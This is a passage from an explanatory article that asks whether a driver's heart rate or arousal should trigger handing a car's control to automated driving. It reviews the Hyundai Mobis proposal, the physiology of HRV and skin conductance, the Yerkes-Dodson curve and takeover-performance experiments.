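# Heart rate and arousal as triggers for handing control from a human operator back to an automated system

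## What is a heart-rate trigger, and what would it switch?

A heart-rate trigger is a rule that changes who controls a partly automated machine based on the operator's heartbeat. In a car, a sensor would measure the driver's pulse, and software would use it to estimate how stressed the driver is. Once the estimate passed some limit, the car would offer to drive itself, or simply start to. The reasoning is that a frightened or overloaded person may drive badly, and a car that can already steer and brake on its own seems an obvious substitute. The same rule could apply to pilots, plant operators or drone crews, but most of the research is on drivers, as is one unusually concrete commercial proposal.

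Hyundai Mobis, the parts-making arm of Hyundai Motor Group, announced a "Smart Cabin Controller" on 23 June 2022. Hyundai Mobis (2022) listed four sensors: a 3D camera that captures posture, an electrocardiogram (ECG) sensor on the steering wheel that records the heart's electrical activity, an ear-worn sensor for brainwaves, and a cabin sensor for temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide. The controller analyses the signals in real time. It opens the windows or draws in outside air when carbon dioxide is too high, and it "recommends switching to the autonomous driving mode" when the ECG indicates high stress.

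Hyundai Mobis's press release is inconsistent about whether the controller switches to autonomous driving when the driver is stressed, as in the summary bullets, or only recommends the switch, as in the body text. Press coverage was inconsistent too. Autocar Professional's *Hyundai Mobis develops integrated vital signs controller for safe driving* uses "switches" in the subheading and "recommends" below it, and TechRadar's *Drunk or drowsy?* added that the system could "even stop the vehicle". Kim (2022), in *Hyundai Mobis' smart cabin*, described on-screen warnings as the present function and even the recommendation as a future upgrade. The parent company's account, Hyundai Motor Group's *Hyundai Mobis M.VICS And Smart Cabin Secures Safe And Sound Autonomous Driving*, also uses "recommends", so the engineers probably intended the controller to recommend the switch.

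Four years later, there is no public sign of the function in a car on sale. In January 2024 Hyundai Mobis presented a system that estimates stress from heartbeat and eye blinks, but it uses the estimate to change the cabin lighting, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Mobis 'Smart Lighting' Reacting to Driver's Situation and Mood*. The monitoring product that the company called ready for mass production a year later watches people with cameras and warns them. Autocar Professional's *Hyundai Mobis unveils new in-cabin monitoring system to enhance safety* (2025) mentions the 2022 heart-rate system only as something the company had "successfully developed". Hyundai Mobis showed more than 60 technologies at its research open day in September 2026. Financial News' *Hyundai Mobis "Beyond Mobility to 'Robotics'"... Showcasing 60 Future Technologies* (2026) highlights some of them, including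 batteries, airbags and a parking controller, but nothing that reads stress. Hyundai's in-house driver-assistance software has also been delayed by two years, to late 2029, with Nvidia filling the gap, according to Jin's *Hyundai Motor to roll out in-house driver-assist system in 2029* (2026).

### Levels, takeovers and handbacks

Hyundai Mobis did not specify what its "autonomous driving mode" would do, which matters because automated systems differ in how much they require of the driver. Engineers usually grade driving automation on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car drives everywhere by itself). At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and brakes while the human must watch the road all the time. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the human can attend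 to something else but must take over when asked.

So a Level 2 car can take over steering from a stressed driver, but the driver still has to monitor the drive, which may not be much of a relief. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, divide driving into steering, speed control and monitoring, and they describe a car by what its driver is doing at the time, whatever the manual requires. They say how much a driver monitors depends partly on workload and arousal. They also cite repeated findings that people are poor supervisors of machines, and the argument that the middle levels of automation may be the most hazardous for this reason. A trigger that turns on Level 2 because the driver is stressed would leave that driver with only monitoring, which stress may already be impairing.

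Control can move in two directions. A takeover is the transfer from the automated system to the human. In a typical one, as *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) lays it out, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and issues a takeover request, often slowing the car at the same time. The driver drops whatever they were doing, looks up, works out what is going on and acts. Takeover time is the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input, and the time budget is how long the driver has before the system disengages. (A driver can have both hands on the wheel well before understanding the traffic, so a short takeover time is not the same as a good takeover.)

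A handback transfers control from the human to the automated system, the reverse of a takeover. Hyundai Mobis proposed a handback, which researchers have studied far less than takeovers. In 2017, Wintersberger, Green and Riener noted in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* that few studies had looked at handbacks. Anyone judging whether stress should trigger one therefore has to rely heavily on experiments in which people receive control.

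Inconsistent vocabulary makes the borrowing harder. Some researchers use "handover" for the transfer from car to driver, some for the transfer from driver to car, and some as a synonym for takeover. In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and traced the inconsistencies to 73 of them. They suggest that every transition contains both a takeover and a handover, since one party takes what the other gives up. Under that definition, a reader can't tell from the word "handover" in a paper's title who ends up driving.

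### From heartbeat to action

Picture a driver on a wet motorway in a car with a heart-rate trigger. The sensor comes first: electrodes in the steering wheel pick up the small voltage that accompanies each heartbeat. Software then finds the beats and boils them down to a feature, say the average heart rate over the last 30 seconds. A model turns the feature into an inferred state, perhaps a stress score from 0 to 100. A threshold follows, for example "above 80 for at least 20 seconds", and when the score meets it the car carries out an action. (The numbers are invented. The Hyundai Mobis release covers the sensor and the action, and gives neither a feature nor a threshold.)

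The sensor and the feature involve measurement, which can fail in ordinary ways, such as when the driver takes a hand off the wheel. The inferred state is an interpretation, because the software uses heart data to estimate the driver's mental state. To set the threshold, the designer has to decide whether it is worse to miss a driver in trouble or to bother one who is fine. Resting heart rates differ a lot between healthy adults, so a fixed limit of, say, 95 beats per minute might trip constantly for one driver and almost never for another. A sensible system would compare each driver with their own baseline.

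One reason to measure drivers' heart rate rather than ask them how they are doing is that people misjudge their own condition. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* (Lohani, Payne and Strayer, 2019) cites a study in which drivers near the end of a three-hour drive reported that their vigilance had improved, while their heart rate and brain activity suggested that it was poor. Another reason is that once the car drives itself, it can no longer assess the person's steering, but it can still measure their heart rate.

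### What the trigger could switch

Proposals for stress triggers tend to run together four actions that have little in common.

The mildest option is a message suggesting automated driving, shown when the software infers that a person driving manually is stressed. Lu and colleagues state that such a suggestion does not make the automation the initiator, because the driver still decides. If the software is wrong, the driver gets an unnecessary message, possibly at a busy moment. If it is right, there is a less obvious drawback. In Lu and colleagues' scheme, whoever gives up control needs to make sure that the other party is able to drive, so the offer requires an already stressed driver to judge whether the car can cope with the current road and weather.

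Taking control without asking removes that judgement and the driver's consent. Lu and colleagues recommend against automation acting on its own except where the human would otherwise get hurt. Their example is a driver having a heart attack, but only if physiological monitoring can detect it reliably. Wintersberger and colleagues are most concerned about handbacks that the system initiates. They say an acute health emergency such as a stroke, a massive drop in driving performance, aggressive driving, or an imminent crash might justify one, but they don't list ordinary stress. They doubt that drivers would accept such paternalism, and they want the system to explain the takeover or try to calm a driver who reacts badly. Calming the driver matters with a stress trigger because taking control from an anxious person could easily increase the signal that caused the takeover.

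A third possibility applies when the car is already driving itself. The trigger could delay or change a takeover request on the grounds that the driver is in no state to take control. The car would then keep control for longer instead of handing it over. Whether it can do so depends on why the transfer is needed. Wintersberger and colleagues distinguish scheduled transfers, such as for a motorway exit that the system knows about miles ahead, from imminent ones, such as when lane markings suddenly fade. Before a motorway exit, the system may be able to warn the driver earlier or carry on to the next exit. When the markings have gone, the car is already at the limit of what it can do, and waiting for the driver's pulse to settle uses up the time available for the takeover.

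The most drastic action is to stop the car. This is called a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic action that ends the drive when nobody can safely continue it. Cars on sale already do a version of this without a heart sensor. Kia's *Determination of unresponsive driver* describes a system that makes an emergency stop if the driver keeps ignoring the warning to hold the wheel. An ignored warning is fairly direct evidence that nobody is driving, but a fast pulse is not, because the person may be driving hard and very well. A car that stops unnecessarily on a motorway also creates a new hazard for everyone behind it.

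A heart signal good enough to justify offering to hand control to the automated system could be not nearly good enough to trigger an emergency stop. Any claim that a trigger "works" is therefore incomplete without the action it would trigger.

### What moves the heart

The heart's pacemaker, a patch of tissue called the sinoatrial node, would fire about 100 times a minute on its own. Two branches of the autonomic nervous system, which runs the organs without conscious effort, adjust that rate. The sympathetic branch, which readies the body for exertion or danger, speeds the heart up. The parasympathetic branch slows it through the vagus nerve and has the stronger effect in a resting adult, which is why most people's resting pulse is well below 100.

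A driver's heart can speed up because the sympathetic branch is stimulating it more or because the parasympathetic branch is slowing it less. Both can produce the same average heart rate, so researchers use heart-rate variability (HRV), the variation in time between successive heartbeats, to distinguish them. The parasympathetic branch acts through the vagus nerve, which can change the heart's timing within about a beat, while the sympathetic branch takes several seconds. Quick beat-to-beat variation therefore mostly reflects vagal activity. For this reason, Laborde, Mosley and Thayer (2017), in *Heart Rate Variability and Cardiac Vagal Tone in Psychophysiological Research*, use HRV as an index of the parasympathetic contribution, but they warn that HRV is much easier to collect than to interpret.

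Breathing causes much of the difficulty. The heart speeds up a little on each in-breath and slows on each out-breath. Quintana and Heathers (2014), in *Considerations in the assessment of heart rate variability in biobehavioral research*, ask whether changes in breathing explain some apparent effects of emotion on the heart. A driver who is talking to a passenger breathes differently from a silent one, and this changes the heartbeat whether or not the conversation is stressful.

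Electrodermal activity (EDA), also called skin conductance, partly avoids this problem. It is the change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating. Most organs receive nerves from both autonomic branches, but *Autonomic nervous system correlates in movement observation and motor imagery* explains that sweat glands receive only sympathetic nerves, and that sweating stops when the sympathetic command stops. A rise in EDA is therefore more specific evidence of sympathetic activity than a rise in heart rate. Most sweat glands exist to cool the body, so a hot car could confound the measurement, but *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing* reports that those on the palms and soles respond more to psychological events than to heat. Lohani and colleagues note that the EDA response lags behind the event and that some people barely show one. EDA also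 cannot distinguish whether the driver is afraid, angry or enjoying music.

### Arousal, stress and workload

Arousal, stress and mental workload are different things, though designers of these systems often write as though they were one quantity. Arousal is how activated the body and brain are, on a scale from deep sleep to panic. Its bodily, brain and felt forms can differ, as when someone's heart is pounding but they feel calm. Stress is narrower. It is the state of a person who judges that a situation demands more than they can cope with, so traffic that stresses one driver may not stress another. Mental workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task is using, whether or not the task bothers them.

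Drivers may have a fast pulse for different reasons. A confident driver merging across three busy lanes has a high workload but perhaps no stress. A driver stuck in stationary traffic on the way to a flight has almost nothing to do but may be very stressed. A driver who has just heard their team score on the radio is highly aroused, but neither overloaded nor unable to cope.

Lohani and colleagues deal with this by placing drivers on a single spectrum of arousal, from passive and drowsy, through a zone of good performance, to over-aroused. The middle zone comes from the old idea that performance follows an inverted U as arousal rises. In their summary of the evidence, heart rate tends to rise and HRV tends to fall with both workload and stress, while drowsiness and disengagement have the opposite effects. They describe the heart findings as mixed and do not claim that any one bodily measure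 identifies any one mental state. The single spectrum may be enough for a system that only has to distinguish a half-asleep operator from a highly activated one, but a trigger meant to detect stress would also have to distinguish stress from other causes of high arousal, such as workload.

### A worked example

Suppose the steering wheel records intervals of 800, 820, 790 and 810 milliseconds between successive heartbeats. Their mean is 805 ms. Dividing the 60,000 ms in a minute by 805 gives a heart rate of about 74.5 beats per minute.

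A common measure of HRV is RMSSD, the root mean square of the differences between successive beat intervals. From each interval to the next, the changes are +20, −30 and +20 ms. Squaring them gives 400, 900 and 400, which removes the minus sign and gives extra weight to the larger jump. The average of the squares is 1,700 ÷ 3, or about 566.7, and the square root of that is the RMSSD:

RMSSD = √((20² + 30² + 20²) ÷ 3) ≈ 23.8 ms

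Unlike heart rate, RMSSD depends on the order of the beats. Sorting the same four intervals from shortest to longest leaves the heart rate at 74.5 beats per minute, but every difference between consecutive intervals becomes 10 ms, so the RMSSD drops to 10 ms.

Four beats are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to assess a driver. A conventional short HRV recording lasts five minutes, or around 370 beats at this heart rate. With only a few beats, a single error dominates the result. If the software misses the beat between the 820 and 790 ms intervals, it records one long interval of 1,610 ms. The heart rate falls to about 56 and the RMSSD rises to about 805 ms, more than thirty times too high. Because a slow pulse and a high RMSSD both suggest relaxation, the error would make the driver appear very calm.

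### What has to be true

A trigger that hands control to the machine when the operator's heart rate indicates stress depends on five claims, all of which must be true.

1. Stress harms performance. If some stressed people drive as well as usual, or better, then a perfect stress detector would still take control from the wrong drivers.
2. Heart rate reveals stress. It has to separate stress from workload, excitement, talking and everything else that quickens the pulse, at least well enough for the action in question.
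3. It does so in time. A five-minute recording is no use for an emergency that lasts five seconds.
4. Errors are rare enough. This depends on the detector and also on the base rate, meaning how often drivers are dangerously stressed in the first place. If they seldom are, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms.
5. The machine is the safer controller at that moment. The comparison is between this stressed human and this particular automation, on this stretch of road in this weather, and the driver's pulse carries no information about how well the automation will cope.

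## How does performance change with arousal?

The claim that stress harms performance usually rests on a curve shaped like an upside-down U. People perform badly when half asleep, improve as arousal rises, do best somewhere in the middle and get worse again as they approach panic. Textbooks call this the Yerkes-Dodson law, and researchers who work on driver monitoring still use it. *Physiological Measures of Risk Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Perello-March, Burns and colleagues, 2022) cites it to argue that a driver who has just been playing a video game or sitting in a video call may be too stressed to take over well, though it mentions that the law has critics. The experiment behind the law was done on mice and measured neither heart rate nor arousal, so it can't show whether every driver has the same curve with its peak at the same heart rate, which would make a trigger easy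 to set.

### Forty mice and two boxes

Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, tested what strength of electric shock makes a mouse learn fastest. They put each mouse in front of a white passageway and a black one, and kept switching their sides. A mouse that entered the white one could go back to its nest, while a mouse that started into the black one got a shock through wires in the floor. Each mouse did ten tests every morning until it had gone three days without a mistake, and its score was the number of tests it needed before the mistakes stopped.

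Yerkes and Dodson began with boxes of medium contrast and three strengths of shock, expecting mice to learn faster as the shocks got stronger, up to the point of injury. Mice learned fastest with the medium shock, needing an average of 80 tests. Only one of the four mice given the weak shock had learned the habit after twenty days, and the strong shock also led to slower learning than the medium one. To save time, Yerkes and Dodson then made the boxes much easier to tell apart, and mice learned fastest with the strongest shock. They ran a third set of tests with boxes that were very hard to tell apart, to check whether difficulty explained the contradiction.

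| Difficulty | Mice per shock strength | Shocks tried, in the researchers' units | Fastest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | Five strengths, 135 to 420 | 420 |
| Medium | 4 | Three strengths, about 125, 300 and 500 | About 300 |
| Hard | 2 | Four strengths, from 135 upwards | 195 |

Mice learned harder discriminations fastest at weaker shocks. As the shock got stronger, learning speed rose and then fell on the medium and hard tasks, but on the easy task it was still highest at the strongest shock tested. Yerkes and Dodson did not go higher because they did not want to injure the animals, and they called their conclusion about the easy task tentative. They attributed an irregularity in the easy-task results to using only four mice per shock strength, and they used only two per strength for the hard task.

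They also noticed that mice facing strong shocks chose as quickly as the others but less carefully. A driver who reacted that way would respond quickly to a takeover request but handle it badly.

### How a shock became arousal

This experiment did not test how well a trained adult does a familiar job. Teigen (1994), in *Yerkes-Dodson*, traces how later researchers changed a law about shock strength and habit formation. Nieuwenhuis (2024), in *Arousal and performance*, dates the main change to the 1950s. Until then, psychologists had used the law's name for the finding that harder tasks have a lower optimum. They then focused on the curved lines in the original figure, relabelling shock strength as motivation or drive and learning speed as performance. They left out the easy task, where the effect was roughly a straight line. Arousal replaced drive on the horizontal axis after physiologists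 found a system in the brain stem that regulates arousal.

Nieuwenhuis would rename the result "Hebb's curve", after the psychologist Donald Hebb. In *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, Hebb (1955) proposed that anything we sense both carries information that guides behaviour, which he called the cue function, and helps keep the cortex active enough to use that information. When arousal is too low, signals reach the sensory areas and go no further, and when it is too high, the general bombardment of the cortex disturbs fine adjustments, perhaps by setting off irrelevant responses. Behaviour is most effective at a level of arousal between these extremes.

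Hebb's evidence on low arousal came from an experiment in which students earned $20 a day for seeing, hearing and touching almost nothing. After four or five hours, they reported that they could no longer follow a connected train of thought. His evidence on high arousal came mostly from accounts of disasters and war. In one study of fires and floods, between 12 and 25 per cent of people responded intelligently, about as many were paralysed or hysterical, and three quarters or more were clearly impaired. He also cited the claim that no more than 15 to 25 per cent of soldiers under attack fire their rifles, a figure that historians have since disputed.

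Nobody's heart rate was recorded in those disasters, and Hebb's curve is a sketch with no data points. Terror can almost certainly ruin performance, but evidence about people who froze in a burning building doesn't show whether a driver whose pulse has risen from 70 to 95 beats per minute is near or past the peak of the curve.

### Why a hard task might suffer sooner

The most popular explanation for why performance falls at high arousal comes from J. A. Easterbrook, who proposed in 1959 that arousal narrows attention. As people become more aroused, they take in fewer cues, and they lose the peripheral ones first. Initially this helps, because the cues they lose are mostly distractions, but eventually they lose cues they need.

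Suppose a road scene contains ten things a driver could attend to. Following a car along an empty road requires two of them, its brake lights and the gap. Merging into fast traffic requires six, including the mirrors, the blind spot and the speed of a lorry two lanes over. If rising arousal cuts the driver's range from ten cues to six, both tasks get easier, since only distractions have gone. If it cuts the range from six to four, the driver following the car still has everything necessary, while the driver who is merging has lost two things that matter. The complex task therefore starts to suffer at a lower level of arousal, which matches the pattern in the mice. (The numbers are invented, and real drivers don't discard cues in perfect order of importance.)

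Nieuwenhuis points out that narrowed attention hampers people in typical laboratory tasks but can be very useful in an emergency, because it focuses them on whatever is most urgent and lets them act quickly. When a child runs into the road, a driver who sees only the child and the brake pedal may be in the right state to respond. The driver's pulse is also likely to jump at that moment, so a heart-rate trigger could switch control at the wrong time.

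Adaptive gain theory, a rival to Easterbrook's account, holds that sustained high arousal loosens a person's focus on the current task and encourages them to explore alternatives, which may help them escape from a bad situation. Both theories predict worse driving at high arousal. Under Easterbrook's account, the driver stares at the lorry ahead and fails to check the mirror, while under adaptive gain theory the driver looks everywhere and neglects the lorry. A warning to look at the road ahead would suit only the second driver, and heart rate can't distinguish between the two.

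### A curve that fits almost any result

The evidence for this well-known law is limited. Nieuwenhuis finds surprisingly few human studies that examined the shape of the relationship, and cites a re-analysis of the 1908 data in which the curve for the hard task became a straight line when learning speed was defined differently. *A disinhibitory circuit mechanism explains a general principle of peak performance* (2024), which did find a curve, also describes the earlier human evidence as "mixed at best".

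Laboratory volunteers seldom become extremely drowsy or extremely frightened, so an experiment may cover only one side of the peak and find a straight line. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the law very hard to refute. If performance improves with arousal, the participants must have been to the left of the peak. If it gets worse, they were to the right, and if it stays the same, they were on both sides of it. The law can accommodate all three results unless somebody says in advance where the peak is.

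*Self-regulating arousal via pupil-based biofeedback* (2023) taught people to make their own pupils larger or smaller, using pupil size as a sign of arousal, and had them do an attention task at the same time. People did better while keeping their pupils small. Some earlier studies had found the same, and others the opposite. The paper suggests that an inverted U might explain the inconsistency, since dull tasks could benefit from more arousal and demanding ones from less. This may well be right, but the explanation was fitted after the results were known, and a designer can't use it to set a threshold. A proper test needs at least three levels of arousal and a prediction, made beforehand, of which level will be best for the task.

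The curve's other weak point is its horizontal axis, which treats arousal as a single quantity. Even Hebb expected arousal to vary in kind as well as amount. Heart rate is a poor measure of arousal on a single scale because two sets of nerves control the heart. Perello-March and colleagues describe how these can become more active together, become less active together, change in opposite directions or act independently. In one sleep study, different measures of arousal gave conflicting results. Two drivers with the same heart rate may therefore be at different points on the curve.

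### Better experiments

The strongest recent support comes from a 2024 experiment by a team in Amsterdam led by Lola Beerendonk and Jorge Mejías. As Nieuwenhuis describes it, the team dealt with the sampling problem by having each participant do around 3,500 trials over several hours, across six tasks that involved picking out faint sounds or images from noise. They adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 75 per cent of the time. Just before each trial, they measured the pupil, which widens with arousal when the light stays constant. They then sorted the trials into 20 equal groups by pupil size and calculated how well people separated signal from noise in each group.

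People were fastest and most accurate when their pupils were medium-sized. A curve fitted the data better than a straight line for both sounds and images, whether people were detecting a signal or telling two apart. The result largely held when the researchers controlled for time spent on the task, since fatigue could otherwise have explained the low-arousal end of the curve.

They also built a model of how a brain circuit might produce the curve. In the model, arousal drives two groups of inhibitory cells. The first group suppresses the neurons that process the evidence, and the second suppresses the first. As arousal rises from a low level, the second group has the stronger effect, so the evidence neurons become more sensitive. Then the second group's activity reaches its maximum while the first group's keeps rising, and sensitivity falls. The model covers only simple decisions. Its original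 version also put the peak at one fixed level of arousal, whereas earlier studies had found a higher optimum for easier tasks.

Performance probably does peak at moderate arousal, at least in this kind of task. But the volunteers were seated and their arousal rose and fell on its own. Even at its highest, it was far below that of a driver skidding towards a barrier.

Faller, Cummings and colleagues (2019) deliberately raised people's arousal to study a way that pilots lose control of aircraft, in which a tense pilot overcorrects a small error, then overcorrects the correction, until the swings become unmanageable. Participants flew a simulated aircraft through a virtual reality course that grew steadily harder over 90 seconds, to provoke this overcorrection and make them crash. Scalp electrodes recorded brain activity that the researchers had linked to excessive arousal. When the activity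 passed a threshold, participants heard a sound and tried to calm themselves (*Interest of neurofeedback training for cognitive performance and risk of brain disorders*, 2024).

With accurate feedback, people flew significantly longer and further before failing, and their pupils and heart-rate variability indicated that their arousal had dropped. This is better evidence that too much arousal harms performance than a correlation would be, because the researchers intervened on arousal and performance changed. However, the task was designed to make people over-aroused, so the result can't show how often ordinary driving does so. Brain signals triggered the feedback, and the heart measure served only as a check. Participants also kept flying while they received information about their own state, which is a much milder intervention than handing control to an automated system.

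### The peak can move

A threshold in beats per minute only makes sense if the arousal level at which performance peaks doesn't change. Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptive arousal regulation* by raising people's arousal with a drug. Twenty-eight men took a placebo, atomoxetine and donepezil in random order, one at each of three full-day sessions. Atomoxetine increases the brain's supply of noradrenaline and dopamine, two chemicals involved in arousal, while donepezil acts on a different one. The men completed 177,460 trials across four visual tasks.

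Atomoxetine raised heart rate and blood pressure and enlarged the pupils by 13 per cent. If the curve were fixed, the extra arousal should have pushed people who had been near the peak over the top and down the far side. Instead the whole curve moved to the right. People still did best in the middle, but it was now the middle of a higher range, and their overall performance did not fall. On the tasks where they had to judge which way a pattern tilted, they were slightly more accurate than on placebo. (Donepezil changed neither their arousal nor the curve.)

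This is a problem for a fixed heart-rate limit. The men's hearts beat faster on atomoxetine days, and a trigger tuned on the placebo day would have treated the increase as a reason to take control from them. Performance seemed to depend on how far their arousal was from its recent average, because the researchers sorted trials by pupil size within each run of 240 to 300 trials.

Beerendonk and colleagues leave open the possibility that very drowsy and very agitated people perform worse overall, with a smaller peak in performance within each state. It is also unclear how long the brain needs to adjust. These men had hours in their new state, whereas a driver's pulse can jump in seconds, which may be too fast for the curve to shift. The researchers suspect that the men were a little under-aroused on placebo, as people often are in long experiments. That would explain the improvement, but not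 why the peak moved. They add that it is notoriously difficult to tell where on the curve a person starts, and that proposed proxies, such as working memory capacity, have not been fully satisfactory.

### Challenge and threat

Another line of research treats coping well and coping badly as distinct states rather than two ranges on a single scale of arousal. In the 1990s the psychologists Jim Blascovich and Joe Tomaka proposed that people doing something that matters to them weigh its demands against their own resources, often unconsciously. People who feel equal to the demands are in a state of challenge, while those who don't are in a state of threat, which is close to what stress means in the context of a trigger. Heart rate rises in both states because the person is engaged and trying.

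The difference lies mainly in what the blood vessels do. In challenge they widen, and the heart pumps considerably more blood per minute. In threat they stay as they were or tighten, and the amount of blood pumped rises little or even falls. Telling the two apart takes two further measurements:

- Cardiac output is the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute, which is heart rate multiplied by the volume per beat.
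- Total peripheral resistance is how strongly the blood vessels resist the flow, calculated as average blood pressure divided by cardiac output.

Suppose two drivers each have a resting pulse of 70 and pump 80 millilitres of blood per beat, or 5.6 litres a minute. When they join a busy motorway, both pulses rise to 95. The first driver still pumps 80 millilitres per beat, so cardiac output rises to 7.6 litres a minute. The second pumps only 60 millilitres per beat, so output barely changes, at 5.7 litres a minute. If both have an average blood pressure of 95 millimetres of mercury, resistance is 95 ÷ 7.6 = 12.5 units for the first driver and 95 ÷ 5.7 = 16.7 for the second. The first driver therefore shows the pattern for challenge and the second shows the pattern for threat, even though their heart rates are the same.

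Researchers often record a third measure, the pre-ejection period, which is the delay between the electrical signal for the heart to contract and blood leaving it. It shortens whether or not the person is coping, so it helps to confirm only that they are engaged.

Researchers normally measure cardiac output with electrodes on the neck and chest, and they also need a blood-pressure reading to calculate vascular resistance. A steering wheel that detects heartbeats provides neither measure. Even both measures would not be enough to decide whether the automated system should take control, because these patterns only tend to go with better or worse performance, and a driver who feels threatened may still drive well.

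### Two drivers and one threshold

Leave those complications aside for a moment and suppose that heart rate is a perfect measure of arousal. Suppose too that the inverted U is correct. The simplest formula for it is

P = Pmax − k(a − a*)²

where P is performance, Pmax is the driver's best performance, a is the current heart rate, a* is the heart rate at which that driver does best, and k sets how steeply performance drops on either side. Take Pmax as 100 and k as 0.04 for two drivers who differ only in where they peak. Driver A is best at 80 beats per minute and driver B at 100. The car takes control from anyone above 90.

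| Heart rate | Driver A's performance | Driver B's performance | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 91 | 51 | Does nothing |
| 80 | 100 | 84 | Does nothing |
| 95 | 91 | 99 | Takes control from both |
| 110 | 64 | 96 | Takes control from both |

At a heart rate of 95 beats per minute, operator A is 15 beats above the rate at which A performs best and has lost 0.04 × 15² = 9 points of performance. Operator B is 5 beats below B's best rate and has lost 1 point. The trigger responds to both in the same way. Calming both to 90 would raise A's score from 91 to 96 but lower B's from 99 to 96, so even a calming message would be a mistake for B.

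The worst score in the table is B's 51 at a heart rate of 65, when B is badly under-aroused, but the trigger doesn't activate. A drives equally badly at 65 and 95, but only the higher heart rate triggers a handover to the automated system. A single upper threshold can't detect a drowsy or disengaged operator, wherever it is set.

Adding a lower heart-rate limit to the upper one would help keep performance above a chosen floor. The heart rate has to stay within √((Pmax − floor) ÷ k) of the rate at which the driver performs best, where Pmax is the driver's maximum performance and k sets how quickly performance falls on either side of that rate. With Pmax = 100, k = 0.04 and a floor of 96, this is √(4 ÷ 0.04) = 10 beats per minute. Driver A performs best at 80, so A's acceptable range is 70 to 90, and driver B performs best at 100, so B's is 90 to 110. The shared threshold of 90 is the correct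 upper limit for A, but it is the lower limit for B, so the car would take over just as B's heart rate rose into the acceptable range.

Comparing each driver with their own resting pulse does not solve the problem either. A and B might both rest at 65, and the correction would then treat them the same even though their peaks are 20 beats apart. The car would have to use each driver's optimum, which it can find only by measuring how well they drive at many different heart rates. The optimum may also change with the task. If heavy traffic lowers A's peak from 80 to 70, A's score at a pulse of 85 falls from 99 to 91. A drug that shifts the whole curve, as atomoxetine did, would require another correction.

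The curve still gives designers reason to watch for both very low and very high arousal, and to worry more about high arousal when the task is complex. If a driver's pulse rises while their steering gets worse, it is reasonable to suspect too much arousal and to start by helping them calm down. But pulse alone doesn't show how well someone is driving or which side of the peak they are on. Finding that out requires data on the driving itself, and a car with those data could respond to the bad steering directly. Pulse is more useful when the car is already driving itself and there is no steering to observe, but then the driver's place on the curve is a guess about a task they haven't yet started.

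## Do stressed drivers take over control badly?

Researchers can test this by stressing people while a simulated car drives itself, telling them to take over, and recording how they steer and brake. In these experiments, stressed or upset drivers generally reacted as quickly as calm ones but sometimes handled the car less smoothly. The evidence that heart rate predicts who will take over badly is weaker, and the results conflict.

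*Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress* (Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro, 2021) calls the link between stress and worse performance in ordinary driving well established. But such findings may not apply to takeovers, because the driver starts out disengaged and an alarm prompts them to act.

Liu, in *Acute stress and takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, a master's thesis from the University of Nottingham's campus in Ningbo, tested takeovers directly. In 2026, Liu reported on 30 people who used a simulated car with conditional automation on a highway and on city streets, under no stress, low stress or high stress. Sensors recorded their pulse and skin conductance, and they filled in a standard anxiety questionnaire. Their answers differed significantly between the three levels, so the method did make people feel more stressed. (Liu also used the recordings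 to train software to detect stress, but a detector can work well whether or not stress does any harm.)

Under high stress, people kept their lane less well on both highways and city roads. They also drove more conservatively on the highway, while nothing else clearly changed in the city. Poor lane keeping is clearly harmful, but a stressed driver who slows down and leaves a bigger gap could be compensating sensibly. Slowing sharply on a highway, though, risks a collision from behind. Liu's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

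### Pleasant and unpleasant arousal

Stress usually combines high arousal with an unpleasant feeling. Psychologists call the pleasantness of a feeling its valence, so panic and delight can have the same arousal but opposite valence. Designers of heart-rate triggers use the pulse as a sign of arousal. If unpleasant feelings, rather than high arousal, make drivers take over badly, these triggers are measuring the wrong thing.

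Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the effects of emotional valence and arousal on takeover performance*, used film clips to separate the effects of how pleasant an emotion is from how arousing it is. They showed 32 university students clips meant to make them sad, angry, happy or calm, from a shooting in *Schindler's List* to footage of trees and flowers, while a simulated car drove itself. Towards the end of the clips, when the car was four seconds from a hazard such as roadworks or a swerving vehicle, it told the driver to take over, and the driver had to change lanes. Each person did this once in each mood and then rated how pleasant and how arousing the clips had been. The researchers dropped one participant who had not followed instructions and analysed the rest by their ratings.

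The researchers counted a takeover as started at the first definite movement of the wheel or a pedal. To measure smoothness, they combined acceleration along the road with acceleration across it:

combined acceleration = √(along² + across²)

A car that brakes at 4 m/s² while swerving at 3 m/s² therefore scores 5. They also measured jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) and time to collision (how long the car would take to hit the hazard if it kept its speed and direction). A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 20 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds.

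| Drivers' rating of their mood | Takeover time | Peak acceleration | Peak jerk | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant, low arousal | 1.88 s | 6.56 m/s² | 113 m/s³ | 0.98 s |
| Unpleasant, high arousal | 1.69 s | 6.14 m/s² | 115 m/s³ | 0.77 s |
| Pleasant, low arousal | 1.79 s | 5.85 m/s² | 94 m/s³ | 0.72 s |
| Pleasant, high arousal | 1.88 s | 3.95 m/s² | 42 m/s³ | 0.67 s |

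Drivers in a pleasant mood took over more smoothly. Averaging the two pleasant rows and the two unpleasant ones, peak acceleration was about 23 per cent lower in a pleasant mood than in an unpleasant one, and peak jerk was about 40 per cent lower. Both effects were statistically significant (p = .04 and p = .01) but modest. Partial eta squared, calculated here as F ÷ (F + error degrees of freedom), is 4.26 ÷ (4.26 + 56) = 0.07 for acceleration and 0.11 for jerk. Valence therefore explained about 7 per cent of the variation in peak acceleration and 11 per cent of the variation in peak jerk, after excluding variation explained by other factors in the analysis.

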